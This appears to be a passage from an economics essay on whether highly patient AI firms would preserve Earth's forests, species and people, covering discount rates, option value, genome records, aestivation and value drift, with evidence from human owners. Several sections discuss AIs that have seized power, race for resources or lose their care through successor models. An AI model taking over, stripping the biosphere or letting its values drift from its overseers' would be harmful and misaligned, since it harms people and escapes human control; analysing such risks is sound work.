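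The usual view also holds when conservation costs money now and brings benefits later. Suppose restoring a mangrove swamp costs 100 and, after twenty years, the swamp begins to protect a coast from storms, a service worth 4 a year forever. That protection is worth 46 today at a discount rate of 4% and 135 at 2%, so the restoration is worthwhile only at the lower rate.

In *Biodiversity valuation and the discount rate problem*, Freeman and Groom (2013) applied ten sets of discount rates to estimates of ecosystem damage from two forestry studies and found a similar problem. They concluded that standard accounting practice is likely to reject biodiversity projects that would benefit society. *Deforestation and the Real Exchange Rate* (Arcand, Guillaumont and Guillaumont Jeanneney, 2005) also supports the usual view. In its theoretical model, lower discount rates and stronger institutions reduce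 the clearing of forest for farmland.

Much of the disagreement arises because people are asking about different decisions. Gowdy, Howarth and Tisdell (2010), in *Discounting, ethics, and options for maintaining biodiversity and ecosystem integrity*, write that a higher rate generally harms nature when people apply it to a specific case, but that a low rate across the whole economy might lead to more investment and more destruction. They recommend using different rates for different purposes. A government could follow this advice and judge the mangrove at 2% and a new mine at 7%. If patient AI firms came to own most of the wealth and pushed r down to 2%, they would apply that rate to everything. They would restore the mangrove if somebody paid for the protection, but also open the mine, which is worth opening only at rates below 5%.

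## Which parts of the Earth a patient AI firm would find useful

The firm that restores the mangrove does so because somebody pays it to protect the coast. Suppose instead that an AI firm has no paying customers. It has a δ near zero and secure title to a large part of the planet, but it doesn't value nature for its own sake. It will keep a forest or a river only if doing so meets a need that the firm can't meet more cheaply another way.

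The table goes through the planet on that assumption. The entries are judgements, since no such firm exists.

| Part of the Earth | Use to the firm | Possible substitutes | Living thing, or only a record? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable ground and climate | Safe sites for machines | Buried, floating or orbiting sites; reflecting sunlight | Living plants help for now |
| Cooling water | Carries away heat | Seawater, air | Neither |
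| Oxygen | Burns fuel, but corrodes metal | Electric power | Neither |
| Sunlight | Power | Nuclear reactors, panels in orbit | Neither; plants compete for it |
| Minerals | Material for machines | Recycling, asteroids | Neither |
| Soils | Hold slopes in place, grow crops and timber | Concrete, synthetic materials | Living, but a few hardy plants may do |
| Forests | Timber, steady rivers, stored carbon | Plantations, dams, carbon-capture machines | Living, but seldom the original species |
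| Wild species | Useful molecules, genes and designs | Laboratory chemistry | Mostly a record |
| People | Labour, repairs, courts that protect property | Robots, other AI systems | Living, at first |

### Ground, water, air and light

Project Natick, a Microsoft experiment, gives some idea of what computers need from their surroundings. In spring 2018, the company lowered a steel tube containing 864 servers to the seabed off Orkney and left it there for two years, while algae, barnacles and sea anemones grew on the outside. Microsoft had filled the tube with dry nitrogen and cooled the servers without using fresh water. The servers failed at one-eighth the rate of servers on land. The engineers' main hypotheses were that nitrogen corrodes parts less than oxygen does, and that nobody was there to bump into anything. So oxygen and people may both have been hazards for the machines.

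The experiment used a single vessel, and steady temperatures may explain part of the result. The servers also came from factories on land and drew power from the local grid. The experiment therefore shows that computers can run without air, fresh water or people nearby, but not that an AI economy could do without them.

A firm that can seal its machines in nitrogen has little reason to strip oxygen from the atmosphere, but it has no reason to replenish the oxygen either. Neglect alone would deplete the oxygen slowly. If every plant died and rotted, the decay would use up less than 1% of the oxygen in the air, so people would starve long before they suffocated. Oxygen would run out as it does in Critch's story only if industry consumed enormous quantities of it.

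Lovelock's point that living things cool the planet gives the firm a better reason to keep them. But scattering reflective particles high in the atmosphere would also cool the planet, and would leave the land free. Machines tolerate a wider range of temperatures than forests do, and are cheaper to cool in cold weather. A patient firm might therefore prefer an Earth ten degrees colder than today's, and that much cooling would kill most tropical forest.

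The firm would compete directly with plants for sunlight. A solar panel turns about 20% of the light it receives into electricity, while most plants store 1% or less as chemical energy. Panels in orbit would avoid this conflict, and cheap capital from patient savers could help pay for them. But that capital would also pay for panels on the ground, and the firm would stop clearing forest only once a panel in orbit cost less than a panel on cleared land.

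### Soils, forests and wild species

Suppose the firm owns a hydroelectric dam below a wooded hillside. If it fells the trees, soil will wash into the reservoir and fill it in 200 years. An owner with δ = 3% would hardly care about that loss, but a perfectly patient owner would, and so has a reason to keep the trees.

The trees don't have to be the ones that grow there now. A plantation of one fast-growing species might hold the soil just as well, but a single disease could kill all of it. A firm that expected to run the dam for centuries would therefore want several species, perhaps a few dozen. It would still have no use for most of the beetles, fungi and orchids in an old forest.

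Wild species are most likely to be useful for their chemistry. In the 1960s, biologists found a bacterium in a Yellowstone hot spring, and one of its enzymes later became a standard tool for copying DNA. Manufacturers now make the enzyme by putting its gene into ordinary laboratory bacteria, so they no longer need the spring.

### People

At first an AI firm would need people to build its chips, repair its power lines and enforce its property rights. *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, a page from If Anyone Builds It, argues that this need would end once AI systems became superintelligent. People can provide many useful things, but they are rarely the best source of any of them. In chess, a human paired with an AI already plays worse than the AI alone. If a superintelligent system wanted a variety of opinions, it could design minds that differed from each other more than people do and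 used less energy.

However, a firm will employ a person whose work is worth 20 a day if that person costs it less than 20, even if a robot would do every job better. But if land grows so valuable that the land feeding this worker could earn 30 a day under solar panels, a firm that owned the land would earn more without the worker.

### The value of waiting to find out

When the biologists took their samples in Yellowstone, they did not know that the bacterium would matter to medicine. If the springs had already been destroyed, nobody would have known what had been lost.

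Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, based an economic argument on this kind of ignorance. The owner of a wild place can put off developing it but can't undo the development. If the owner expects to learn more about what the place is worth, keeping it has an extra value, which economists call quasi-option value. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, explains this value with a two-period example, and the same figures work for a valley that an AI firm might clear.

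Clearing the valley would earn the firm 100 after costs. There is an even chance that the valley's species would be worth 200 to the firm and an even chance that they would be worth nothing, and the firm will find out next period. Compared with keeping the valley for good:

- If the firm clears now, it gains 100 and loses species worth 100 on average, so it gains nothing overall.
- If the firm waits, half the time it learns that the species are worthless, clears the valley and gains 100. The other half of the time it keeps the valley. On average it gains 50, one period later.

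The gain from waiting is therefore 50β, which is 50 for a perfectly patient firm and 25 for a firm with β = 0.5. A firm doesn't have to be averse to risk to gain from waiting, because the calculation uses only averages.

The firm's patience can also determine whether it waits at all. In another of Traeger's examples, clearing now is worth 100 on average and waiting is worth 150β, so the firm waits to find out what is in the valley only if β is above two thirds. A less patient firm would destroy the valley without finding out. This is probably the best instrumental argument for the fourth premise, that a patient agent does not ruin what it will need later.

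But as in Hotelling's test, the choice of a firm that can invest its profits depends on r, not δ. Suppose the answer takes ten years to arrive. If investments return 2% a year, waiting is worth 123 and the firm waits. If they return 30%, waiting is worth only 11, and even a firm with δ = 0 clears the valley.

### What a record saves

Option value comes from what the firm might learn. Hanemann (1989) showed in *Information and the concept of option value* that when the choice is between full development and none, option value can't exceed the value of the information in the decision. So if the firm can learn the same things from a record, it has less reason to keep the valley.

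The table uses the first example again, with β = 1, but the firm now sequences and samples every species before it clears anything. Recording costs nothing, and the record preserves part of whatever value the species turn out to have.

| Share of the species' worth that the record saves | Gain from clearing now | Gain from waiting and then choosing | Advantage of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 50 | 50 |
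| 25% | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| 50% | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| 80% | 80 | 80 | 0 |

Even a record that preserves only half of a species' value removes the whole option value of waiting. If the species turned out to be worth 200, clearing the valley would lose only 100, and the profit on the land would cover that. The firm would have no reason to wait to find out the species' worth, because the answer couldn't change its decision.

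This threshold depends on how the value is spread. If the species had a 5% chance of being worth 2,000, their average worth would still be 100, but the record would have to preserve 95% of their value before waiting stopped being worthwhile. Option value therefore lasts longest where a species might be extremely valuable in a way the record would miss.

Scientists have so far sequenced only about 1% of the 1.67 million known species of animals, plants, fungi and protists, according to the Wellcome Sanger Institute. The Earth BioGenome Project, which aims to sequence them all to a high standard, was approaching 10,000 reference genomes in 2026, or about 0.6% of the 1.8 million species it now counts as named. If the number of genomes doubled every year from then on, the project would finish in less than eight years. AI firms could easily afford that, and they might see sequencing as the cheap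 alternative to keeping the forests.

A collection with one genome from every named species would still leave out the unnamed species, and it would show little of the variation within each species. Nobody can yet make a whale from its genome, which doesn't contain a womb or the songs that whales learn from each other. A list of genomes also isn't enough to work out how a rainforest recovers from drought.

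How much this matters depends on what the firm wants. A firm that wants to make an enzyme needs only the gene. A firm that wants to predict how a forest responds to drought needs either the forest or a very good simulation, and it would probably need the living forest to check the simulation.

A firm with good enough records might even hope to bring an ecosystem back. It would then compare the cost of keeping the ecosystem with the cost of restoring it, multiplied by the chance of needing it again. Suppose keeping a forest costs the firm 200 in lost income, while restoring it would cost 1,000. If there is only a 10% chance that the firm will need the forest again, the expected cost of restoring it is 100, so the firm clears the forest and takes the risk. *Epistle to the Successor* (Chakrabarti, 2025), an open letter that asks future AI systems to spare life on Earth, argues that keeping the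 biosphere may cost less than destroying it and later resurrecting it. This is plausible, but a firm that will probably never want the biosphere back may still save money by destroying it.

### Curiosity

Some writers expect advanced AI systems to preserve life because they will want to study it. *Instrumental Convergence to Complexity Preservation* argues that an intelligent agent improves its understanding of the world by finding patterns in complex things, so almost any agent has a reason to seek out complexity. Chakrabarti adds that humans are a real example of an advanced species produced by evolution, so studying them might help an AI understand other such species it meets.

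Curiosity would give a firm a reason to keep some of nature, but possibly only a small amount. Ecologists have a rule of thumb that a tenth of a habitat holds about half of its species and a hundredth holds about a quarter. A firm that wanted specimens could therefore keep a large share of the species on very little land, at least for a while. Small reserves go on losing species after the surrounding forest has gone. The firm might also learn all it wanted to know before it had studied every species.

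An AI's interests might also be as selective as people's, but with different favourites. *Won't AI want to keep us happy and healthy*, also from If Anyone Builds It, points out that people campaign for pandas while the giant earwig dies out almost unnoticed. A system that mainly wanted to understand minds might keep a few thousand people and some apes, and lose interest in plants.

For some purposes, however, a record can't replace the living thing. *Why ASI Might Preserve Its Progenitors* suggests that a superintelligent AI might spare its creators to show other civilisations that it is stable and restrained. A file of human genomes would do little to reassure them, and might suggest that the AI had killed its creators. A patient AI would also give full weight to a meeting a billion years from now, which an impatient one would ignore. But the argument depends on other civilisations that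 may not exist and whose reactions nobody can predict. It also gives the AI much more reason to spare people than forests, because the AI would be trying to show restraint towards its creators.

### Caution about unknown dependencies

The firm might need parts of the living world without knowing it. In 1991, eight people moved into Biosphere 2, a sealed complex of farms and small wild habitats in Arizona. Over the next 16 months, oxygen inside fell from about 21% of the air to about 14%, largely because microbes in the rich soil used it faster than the plants replaced it. The designers had not expected this, despite years of planning.

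A patient firm should take such surprises seriously, because it has a very long future to lose. Suppose the firm is worth 1,000,000 and clearing the last forests would add 500. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that losing the forests would somehow destroy the firm, the expected loss is 1,000, so the firm should leave the forests alone. Clearing them becomes worthwhile if the chance is below 1 in 2,000.

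This reason for restraint weakens as the firm learns more. Biosphere 2 had to keep people alive with air, food and water in the right proportions, whereas the Natick servers ran for two years on nitrogen, electricity and cold seawater. An AI firm could go further and build factories on the Moon, which has no biosphere. If the factories ran and repaired themselves for a century without supplies from Earth, the firm would have strong evidence that it could operate without forests. A patient firm would be more willing than an impatient one to wait that long.

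Caution may therefore protect forests most in the early decades of an AI economy, when firms know least about what they depend on. But growth and returns might also be highest in those decades, so firms would give up the most by waiting.

### Saving energy for a colder universe

Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, describe what extreme patience might look like. To explain why astronomers see no sign of alien civilisations, they suggest that the aliens are waiting for the universe to cool down. They call this "aestivating", the term for animals sleeping through a hot summer.

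The reason is the cost of erasing information. Computers have to erase bits to correct their errors, and by a principle named after the physicist Rolf Landauer, erasing one bit uses at least this much energy:

E = kT ln 2

Here T is the temperature of the place where the waste heat goes and k is a physical constant. Halving the temperature halves the minimum energy required. The background radiation that fills space is now about 3 degrees above absolute zero, and as the universe expands, the radiation will cool to its lowest temperature in about 1.4 trillion years. Sandberg and colleagues calculate that a unit of energy could then power about 10^30 times as much computation as it can today. Converting the Earth's mass to energy at that time would power more computation than converting the mass of the whole observable universe would now.

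Sandberg and colleagues expect practical limits to reduce the gain from waiting, though it should remain astronomical. Waiting would also take extreme patience, because a 10^30-fold gain over 1.4 trillion years is only about 0.000000005% a year. If an agent values every computation equally, a discount rate δ above that makes it better to compute now, and so does a yearly risk above that of losing the stored energy. They reply that a civilisation could switch itself off and not experience the wait, which might deal with impatience but wouldn't prevent theft. They assume that the sleeping civilisation has settled its internal disputes and left machines on guard.

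*Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'* (Bennett, Hanson and Riedel, 2019) replies that there is no reason to wait. Erasing a bit moves disorder from the computer to somewhere else. Sandberg and colleagues think the temperature of space matters because they assume the disorder has to go into the background radiation, but it can go into any matter that isn't yet completely disordered. For example, a civilisation with a hot rock and a cold rock can run an engine on the heat that flows between them, and use it to erase bits until both rocks reach the same temperature. The number of bits it can erase depends on how much order the rocks started with, and waiting doesn't increase it.

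The universe is still full of such matter. According to Bennett and colleagues, a civilisation gains from waiting only after it has taken control of all the matter it can reach and used up the order in it. The cooling of space gives it another reason to seize matter, even if it is inert, because it could build that matter into containers that trap radiation. They warn that their model of the universe is crude, and that a more realistic one might undermine both sides of the argument.

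The most patient agents would hoard matter if Sandberg and colleagues are right, or seize it and start using it if Bennett and colleagues are right. Neither strategy gives an agent a reason to keep the Earth as a living planet. Hoarding could eventually mean using the whole planet as fuel, which is how the calculation about the Earth's mass treats it.

Sandberg and colleagues found that putting out the stars to save their energy probably isn't worth the trouble. A typical star radiates only about 0.07% of its mass over its lifetime, so an agent that could turn all of the mass into energy would lose very little by letting it shine. Had the loss been large, they write, stopping the fusion or capturing the light would have been rational. An agent that could get energy only by fusing hydrogen would lose more than a tenth of everything a star like the Sun could supply, so putting it out might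 well be worthwhile. In either case, the agent's decision about the Sun would not depend on the forests that live on its light.

Bennett and colleagues end by hoping that a civilisation able to store most of the universe's mass would keep a few stars as "a grand public art project". Keeping them would use only a small fraction of all resources, but the civilisation would have to like stars enough to do it.

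## Whether a patient agent that cares a little about the Earth would save it

Suppose an AI firm cares about the Earth for its own sake, but only enough to give up a millionth of everything it will ever own to keep the planet alive. That could be enough to save the Earth if the firm keeps caring despite competition and doing so requires less than that millionth.

### Compete now, spend later

*Transcript of Beren Millidge's Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop* (2025) describes a common worry about the first of these conditions and credits it to Scott Alexander's essay *Meditations on Moloch*. AI systems can copy themselves very quickly, so competition among them may become extremely harsh. Agents would then lose any value that didn't help them compete, probably including a fondness for beetles.

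The usual reply is that a patient agent can wait before acting on its values. Suppose two AI firms are equally rich and earn the same return, but one wants only market share, while the other cares about the Earth and spends 1% of its wealth on it every year. After a century, the caring firm is a little over a third as rich as its rival, and after a thousand years it is about 1/23,000 as rich. If it instead reinvests everything for a thousand years before spending anything, the two firms stay equally rich until then. If it spent a millionth of its wealth every year, it would still be 99.9% as rich as its rival after a thousand years.

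Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) applies this idea to a contest between humans and AI systems with different goals. Christiano assumes that whatever strategy such an AI uses to influence the distant future, a similarly sized group of humans can copy it and gain a similar amount of "flexible influence". He uses this as a premise for other arguments and doesn't claim to have proved it. In Carlsmith's example, a utilitarian competes with an agent that only wants paperclips. Both gather resources in the same way and differ only in what they finally make.

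Competition might favour generous values. If patient savers come to own most of the wealth, the outcome depends on what they want for the distant future. People often sound kinder when they talk about the distant future than they do in daily life, and AI systems trained on human writing might pick up some of that. But an agent can want a green planet in the year 3000 without wanting to protect any particular animal alive in 2050.

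### Keeping the value for a thousand years

A firm that waits also has to make sure it still cares when the time comes to spend. Human organisations are not very good at this. A foundation's aims gradually move towards the beliefs of the new staff it keeps hiring. An AI firm would have a similar problem each time it replaced its model.

Suppose a careful firm tests every new model and grows by 9% a year, while a careless firm skips the tests and grows by 10%. After a century, the careful firm is 40% as rich as the careless one. But the careless firm replaces its model every year, and each replacement has a 1% chance of ending the firm's care for the Earth, so after a century it has a 37% chance of still caring. On average, the two firms end up with almost the same amount of money for the Earth, which is less than half of what a firm would have if it could pass on its values perfectly at no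 cost.

A firm that will accept any powerful successor has an advantage over both. It doesn't need the tests, and it has no concern for the Earth that could be lost. While this advantage lasts, competition can keep shaping what firms value, however patient they are.

Computers may make it easier to pass on values. A program can store several copies of its goal and correct any copy that differs from the rest. But this only works if the goal is written down, and nobody can yet locate the part of a neural network that holds its goals. A more intelligent successor might also interpret the same words differently. It might decide that a detailed simulation counts as the living Earth, or that a kinder planet would have no parasites. The firm could regard either change as an improvement, even though it might destroy the existing forests.

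Slight care for the Earth should be more likely to survive if patient agents arrive after only a few generations, as the earlier discussion of selection on values suggested. If each generation has a 1% chance of losing that care, it has an even chance of lasting 69 generations. A firm that replaced its model every month would go through 69 generations in less than six years.

### A museum can wait, but a species can't

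Money, chips and factories give their owner flexible influence because the owner can decide later how to use them. A firm that wants to build a vast museum loses nothing by waiting a thousand years. But a species needs its habitat every year, and a firm that clears the habitat now can't use its later fortune to bring back everything that lived there.

Wei Dai, in a comment below Christiano's essay, notes that people could copy an AI's strategy and still not get most of what they want, for instance if they need it soon. Carlsmith says the assumption could fail in a related way, if the most competitive strategy involves something that one agent hates and its rival doesn't mind. An example is clearing a rainforest to build factories when only one of two competing firms cares about the rainforest.

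Whether the firm would save the Earth depends largely on what exactly it cares about. If it wants there to be forests somewhere, it can grow first and plant them later, perhaps on other planets. But it has to start paying for conservation now if it wants to keep a particular existing forest and the animals in it.

Paying to save the Earth now is expensive because that wealth could compound instead. At 10% a year, one unit would grow to about 13,800 units after a century. Patience can lead an agent to give this lost future wealth more weight.

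Suppose a firm could earn one unit today by clearing a forest, and it values each year of the forest's existence as much as *v* units of goods. If a firm with a discount rate of δ = 12% cleared the forest, it would spend the unit at once, because it discounts the future faster than money grows. It values the forest at *v*/0.12, so it keeps the forest if *v* is more than 0.12.

A firm with δ = 1% could invest the unit for a century and then spend the 13,800 units, which are worth about 5,100 to it today. It values the forest at 100*v*, so it keeps the forest only if *v* is more than 51. To keep the forest, the patient firm therefore has to value each year of it more than 400 times as highly as the impatient firm would have to.

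This result assumes that the firm values its ten-thousandth unit as much as its first (θ = 0). With θ = 1, patience has no effect on the decision. If the firm gives up 1% of its wealth to save the forest, then in every future year it has the forest and 1% less to spend. Patience raises the weight of the benefit and the loss by the same proportion, so the firm's choice depends on what share of its wealth the forest costs.

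### How small a share the Earth is

The Earth is a tiny part of what an advanced civilisation could reach. *On Eating the Sun* points out that the Sun contains the vast majority of the mass within four light-years of us. About one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light reaches the Earth. A firm that surrounded the Sun with solar panels could leave a gap for the Earth and lose almost none of its income.

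Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025) estimates how much AIs that have seized power would lose by sparing people or the Earth. Keeping people physically alive would probably slow the AIs' industrial expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. Delay permanently reduces the resources available to them, because the expansion of the universe keeps carrying distant galaxies out of reach. Preserving the Earth would use up more than keeping people alive, but probably still less than a billionth of the resources the AIs could eventually use. A firm willing to give up a millionth would accept a loss a thousand times larger than that.

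Even if saving the Earth meant giving up only a little sunlight, a firm that didn't care at all would rather keep the sunlight. Redwood Research estimates perhaps an 85% chance that AIs would have at least a small motive to keep humans alive, either because they cared themselves or because someone else would pay them, and about a 20% chance that a small motive wouldn't be enough. A commenter puts the chance that AIs would care even a little at no more than 10 to 15%, and expects that an AI with a distorted concern for humans would be more likely to simulate people who constantly praise it.

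These are rough guesses, and they are about people. An AI could keep people alive in a shelter while its industry boiled the oceans, as Redwood Research notes, or perhaps copy their minds onto computers for around a trillionth of its resources. So caring somewhat about humans is not enough to save the forests. Redwood Research also observes that people and organisations almost never do a good job on tiny aims that need few resources and have little to do with their main work. It thinks AIs running a huge industrial expansion might do better.

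### The price at the start

The estimate of a billionth is what the AIs would give up to save the Earth, as a share of everything they could eventually have. Early on, though, an AI firm has hardly any resources beyond the Earth. Its mines, factories and power stations are all on Earth, and it needs them to build the first machines in space.

The table starts when industry uses as much power as all the sunlight that strikes the Earth, and assumes that its use then grows by 30% a year.

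| Years from the start | The Earth's sunlight as a share of the power industry uses |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 18 | About 1% |
| 53 | About a millionth |
| 82 | About one part in 2.2 billion |

If the firm compared the Earth's sunlight only with its current power use, it would take about 53 years to decide that the sunlight was a small enough amount to give up to spare the Earth. By then it might have covered the forests with solar panels.

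A patient firm with no rivals can avoid this mistake by considering from the start how much it will lose in the end. Suppose it leaves the Earth alone and starts expanding from the Moon with a tenth of the capital it could have used. At 30% growth, this puts it about nine years behind. If it loses at most a billionth of everything it could reach for each year of delay, it loses at most nine billionths in total, so it saves the Earth.

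Suppose the caring firm has one equally rich rival that uses everything the Earth can offer, and so starts with ten times as much capital. The rival keeps that lead if both grow at the same rate. If they end up dividing space in proportion to their wealth, the caring firm gets one eleventh instead of half. It loses 82% of that half, far more than the millionth it was willing to give up.

Redwood Research also lists an industrial race between AIs that can't coordinate as a case where a small motive to save the Earth may fail. This is a serious problem for the hopeful argument, which relies on competition to put patient agents in charge. An agent gives up the least by saving the Earth when it has no competitors, or when all the competitors have agreed to leave the Earth alone.

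The race could do less damage if the early lead didn't last. If both firms soon reached the same maximum speed and could easily defend what they claimed, the caring firm might lose only the places its rival reached first. As with Carlsmith's locusts, much depends on the physics of space travel and war, which nobody knows very well.

### A rule for every firm

The caring firm loses so much because it is the only one that holds back. If both firms agree to leave the Earth alone and start from the Moon with a tenth of their capital, both are nine years late, but each still gets half.

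Extreme patience helps most here because it gives a firm much less reason to refuse such an agreement. A perfectly patient firm loses at most nine billionths of what it wants by agreeing. For a less patient firm, a nine-year delay to everything else it wants means losing nearly 9% of its total value if δ = 1%, and over a third if δ = 5%.

But a firm that gives the Earth a weight of only a millionth would have to be almost perfectly patient to save it. If its δ were above about 0.00001% a year, the nine-year delay would matter more to it than the Earth. Selection may not produce a δ close to that low. The limit in Stefanski and Trew's model of human families is about 2.2% a year, which is roughly 200,000 times too high.

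Redwood Research also says that slight care might not be enough if an AI is impatient. It adds that impatient AIs would have less reason to seize power and would be more willing to make deals with humans. People might therefore be able to persuade an impatient AI to leave the Earth alone by offering it something it wanted soon.

Firms that each care a little can also pool their money. Suppose an owner would earn 1 by clearing a forest, and each of a hundred firms would pay up to 0.02 to keep it. No firm would buy the forest alone, but if each paid 0.01, together they could compensate the owner, and each firm would be better off. Each would do better still if the others paid and it didn't. A contract that took effect only if every firm signed could solve this, since a firm that refused would then lose the forest.

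A firm can also use a contract to pay later for a forest it needs to protect now. It could promise the owner 13,800 units in a century instead of paying one unit today. If investments return 10% a year, the two cost the same. So borrowing can help a firm that has no spare cash, but it doesn't make the forest cheaper.

Caring about something can also make a firm vulnerable. Carlsmith gives the example of good agents that have to protect frail biological humans when their competitors don't. A rival could threaten to burn a forest unless the caring firm gave up some territory. A firm that put only a millionth of its concern on the forest would never concede much, but it would also do little to defend the forest.

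### Early claims and human owners

Even if competition selects against firms that care about the Earth, such a firm may be able to preserve a forest it already owns. If it refuses to clear the land, its rivals grow faster and its share of all wealth shrinks. But the forest can still survive as long as the firm covers its costs and its richer rivals respect its ownership.

But a firm that cares only a little may sell if the price is high enough, as in the earlier example of the energy company's bid for a valley. One solution is a covenant, a legal restriction on the land that binds later owners too. A firm that expects its successors to stop caring has a good reason to sign one early, because the covenant lasts as long as somebody enforces it.

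Human owners may give the Earth far more than a millionth of their concern, since most of them live on it. A commenter on *On Eating the Sun* expects that under even a vaguely democratic system, many people, and probably the vast majority, would want to keep living on Earth in their physical bodies. The commenter therefore thinks humanity probably won't dismantle the Sun if it stays in power. This argument doesn't require AI systems to care about anything, but it does require people to keep enough control to get what they want.

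It also matters when people have to pay. If they kept 1% of all wealth, and the Earth's sunlight cost a share of all wealth equal to its share of the energy supply, they couldn't afford it at the start of the table. Buying it would take roughly everything they had after about 18 years, but only about a ten-thousandth of their wealth after 53 years. People are therefore in a much stronger position if they already own the land and protect it by law before the rapid growth begins, because they then don't have to buy the Earth when it is most expensive. They may still have to turn down extremely high offers for it.

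## What human owners with long horizons have done

No AI firm has yet owned a forest or a fishery for long, so evidence on how owners with long horizons behave has to come from people. Few of the relevant studies measure δ, and most instead compare owners who differ in something that should have a similar effect, such as the risk of losing an asset or how long their managers must wait for a bonus.

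### Forests and oil under secure ownership

A risk of seizure works like a higher discount rate, so owners in politically safe countries should act as if they were more patient. Bohn and Deacon (1997), in *Ownership Risk, Investment, and the Use of Natural Resources*, tested this on forests and oil. They couldn't observe owners' sense of security, so they estimated how a country's type of government and level of political violence affect total investment, and used the results to score each country's safety.

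They then compared changes in forest area in 71 countries between 1980 and 1985. In a country one standard deviation safer than another, the five-year change was 2.3 percentage points better, about half the size of the average change. If that gap lasted for a century, the safer country would have roughly 1.6 times as much forest as an otherwise identical one.

The forest result is fairly fragile. When Bohn and Deacon used a method that gives less weight to unusual countries, the estimate halved and was no longer statistically significant. They also had data only on forest area. If a safe country had replaced its old trees with young ones, as the patient owner did in the earlier forest example, this measure would have shown no loss once the new trees had grown.

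For oil, safety had the opposite effect. A country one standard deviation safer drilled 46% more wells and pumped its known reserves 25% faster. Wells and pipelines are expensive, and investors are reluctant to build them where somebody may seize them. This pattern fits Farzin's argument that a lower discount rate can speed up extraction. But safe countries differ from dangerous ones in many other ways, and the oil results disappear when each country is compared only with itself over time. In Iran, Iraq and Oman, where ownership was especially insecure, production sped up when the risk rose.

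Parker and Leonard's *Private Versus Government Ownership of Natural Resources* compares types of land ownership within the Fort Berthold Indian reservation in North Dakota, rather than across countries. Past policies left a patchwork of private, government and jointly owned land there above the same oil-bearing shale. During the fracking boom of 2005 to 2015, private ownership led to more oil production than government ownership, except on very small parcels. Private owners had a strong reason to extract the oil, and secure title made this easier.

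The effect of risk is also uncertain when several firms share a natural resource. Laurent-Lucchetti and Santugini (2012), in *Ownership risk and the use of common-pool natural resources*, model firms that don't know which of them will lose access. Each firm has a reason to extract more now, in case it is expelled. But each firm also has a reason to leave more for later, because it will have fewer rivals if it keeps its access.

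### Fisheries with catch shares

A catch share gives a fisher, a community or a cooperative a fixed fraction of the total catch that scientists set for a fishery. The holder no longer has to race other boats, and the share gains value if the fish become more plentiful. *Can Catch Shares Prevent Fisheries Collapse?* (Costello, Gaines and Lynham, 2008) compared 121 fisheries that had adopted catch shares by 2003 with the other fisheries in a database of 11,135.

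Costello and colleagues counted a fishery as collapsed if its catch had fallen below 10% of its recorded peak. By 2003, about 27% of the world's fisheries had collapsed, but the rate was about half as high among those with catch shares. Governments might have given catch shares to fisheries that were already healthier, so they also compared each fishery that had catch shares with similar ones that didn't. The gap shrank to about 7 percentage points but grew by roughly half a point for every year the shares had been in place, which was enough to cancel the worldwide trend towards collapse. They estimate that if every fishery had adopted catch shares in 1970, only 9% would have been in collapse in 2003.

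This is probably the best evidence that secure owners conserve a living stock. Costello and colleagues also think Clark's case, in which an owner gains by catching everything and investing the money, is rare in practice and limited to extremely slow-growing species.

But Costello and colleagues relied on catches because no worldwide database of fish populations existed, so their study doesn't show that the fish recovered. A fishery that once landed 1,000 tonnes a year and now lands 150 has not collapsed by their definition, though its stock may be in poor condition. The definition also counts a fishery as collapsed if a government has closed it to let the fish recover.

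The study provides even less evidence about the rest of the ecosystem. Someone who owns a share of the cod catch gains from having more cod, but gains nothing from the corals and sharks that the nets destroy. If seals eat the cod, the owner may want fewer seals. An earlier study that Costello and colleagues discuss found that fisheries in seas with more species were less likely to collapse, which gives owners some reason to protect other species. But the owner would pay the full cost of sparing the sharks and receive only part of the benefit.

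Catch shares also combine ownership with regulation, because regulators, not the owners, set the total catch. A patient AI firm that owned a whole fishery would set its own limit.

### Managers with long-term pay

Companies that plan far ahead may be cleaner only because they can afford to be. *Does a Long-Term Orientation Create Value?* (Flammer and Bansal, 2017) addresses this problem by comparing companies where shareholder proposals to tie executives' pay to long-term results narrowly passed with companies where they narrowly failed. Whether a proposal gets 49.9% or 50.1% of the vote is mostly luck, so the two groups should otherwise be alike. The study covers 808 votes at American companies from 1997 to 2012, of which 65 were within five points of the threshold.

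Two to four years after a narrow win, a company's environmental rating was 0.17 points higher than it would otherwise have been. The rating counts environmental strengths, so this is one extra strength for every six companies. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% range from about 0.02 to 0.32.

The vote changed the managers' incentives without changing who owned the company, so this is unusually good evidence about the effect of a longer horizon. But the rating adds up strengths without subtracting harms, so a company could gain a point for a recycling scheme while emitting more smoke. The sample also included only companies whose shareholders had already pressed for long-term pay.

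A narrow win also raised the share price by about 1.1% on the day of the vote, and after two years the companies earned more on their assets. Their managers had apparently been passing up environmental spending that would have paid for itself. This supports the claim that patient owners look after nature when doing so is profitable, but not that they would do it at a loss.

### Owners with long horizons

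Shareholders press public companies to report good results every quarter, and private companies face much less of this pressure. Shive and Forster (2019) compared the two in *Corporate governance and pollution externalities of public and private firms*, using US government pollution records from 2007 to 2016. Independent private firms emitted about a third of a standard deviation less greenhouse gas than similar public firms. Firms owned by private equity investors, who buy companies to improve and resell them, emitted about as much as public firms.

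A longer horizon may explain part of this difference. Among public firms, Shive and Forster found higher emissions where investors put more pressure on short-term earnings. But emissions were also higher at firms that promised large payments to executives who lost their jobs, which should make executives worry less about a bad quarter. Ownership also differed in other ways, since the most common type of private energy firm was a cooperative owned by its customers, who may have cared about more than profit.

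Studies of investors who hold shares for a long time give mixed results:

- Starks, Venkat and Zhu (2021), in *Corporate ESG Profiles and Investor Horizons*, found that long-term investors put more money into companies with good environmental, social and governance ratings. This may mean only that they buy shares in cleaner companies, not that they make companies cleaner.
- Lu, Zhang and Ma, in *Heterogeneous Institutional Investor Response to Firm Environmental Regulatory Risk*, found that banks, insurers and pension funds moved *towards* companies at greater risk from environmental regulation, while investors with shorter horizons moved away. One possible reason is that a patient investor can buy the shares cheaply and wait for the danger to pass.
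- *Institutional investors and corporate environmental costs* (2024) links institutional ownership to less environmental damage, but long-term foreign investors, especially those from advanced economies, account for the effect. Their home countries' attitudes may matter as much as their horizons.
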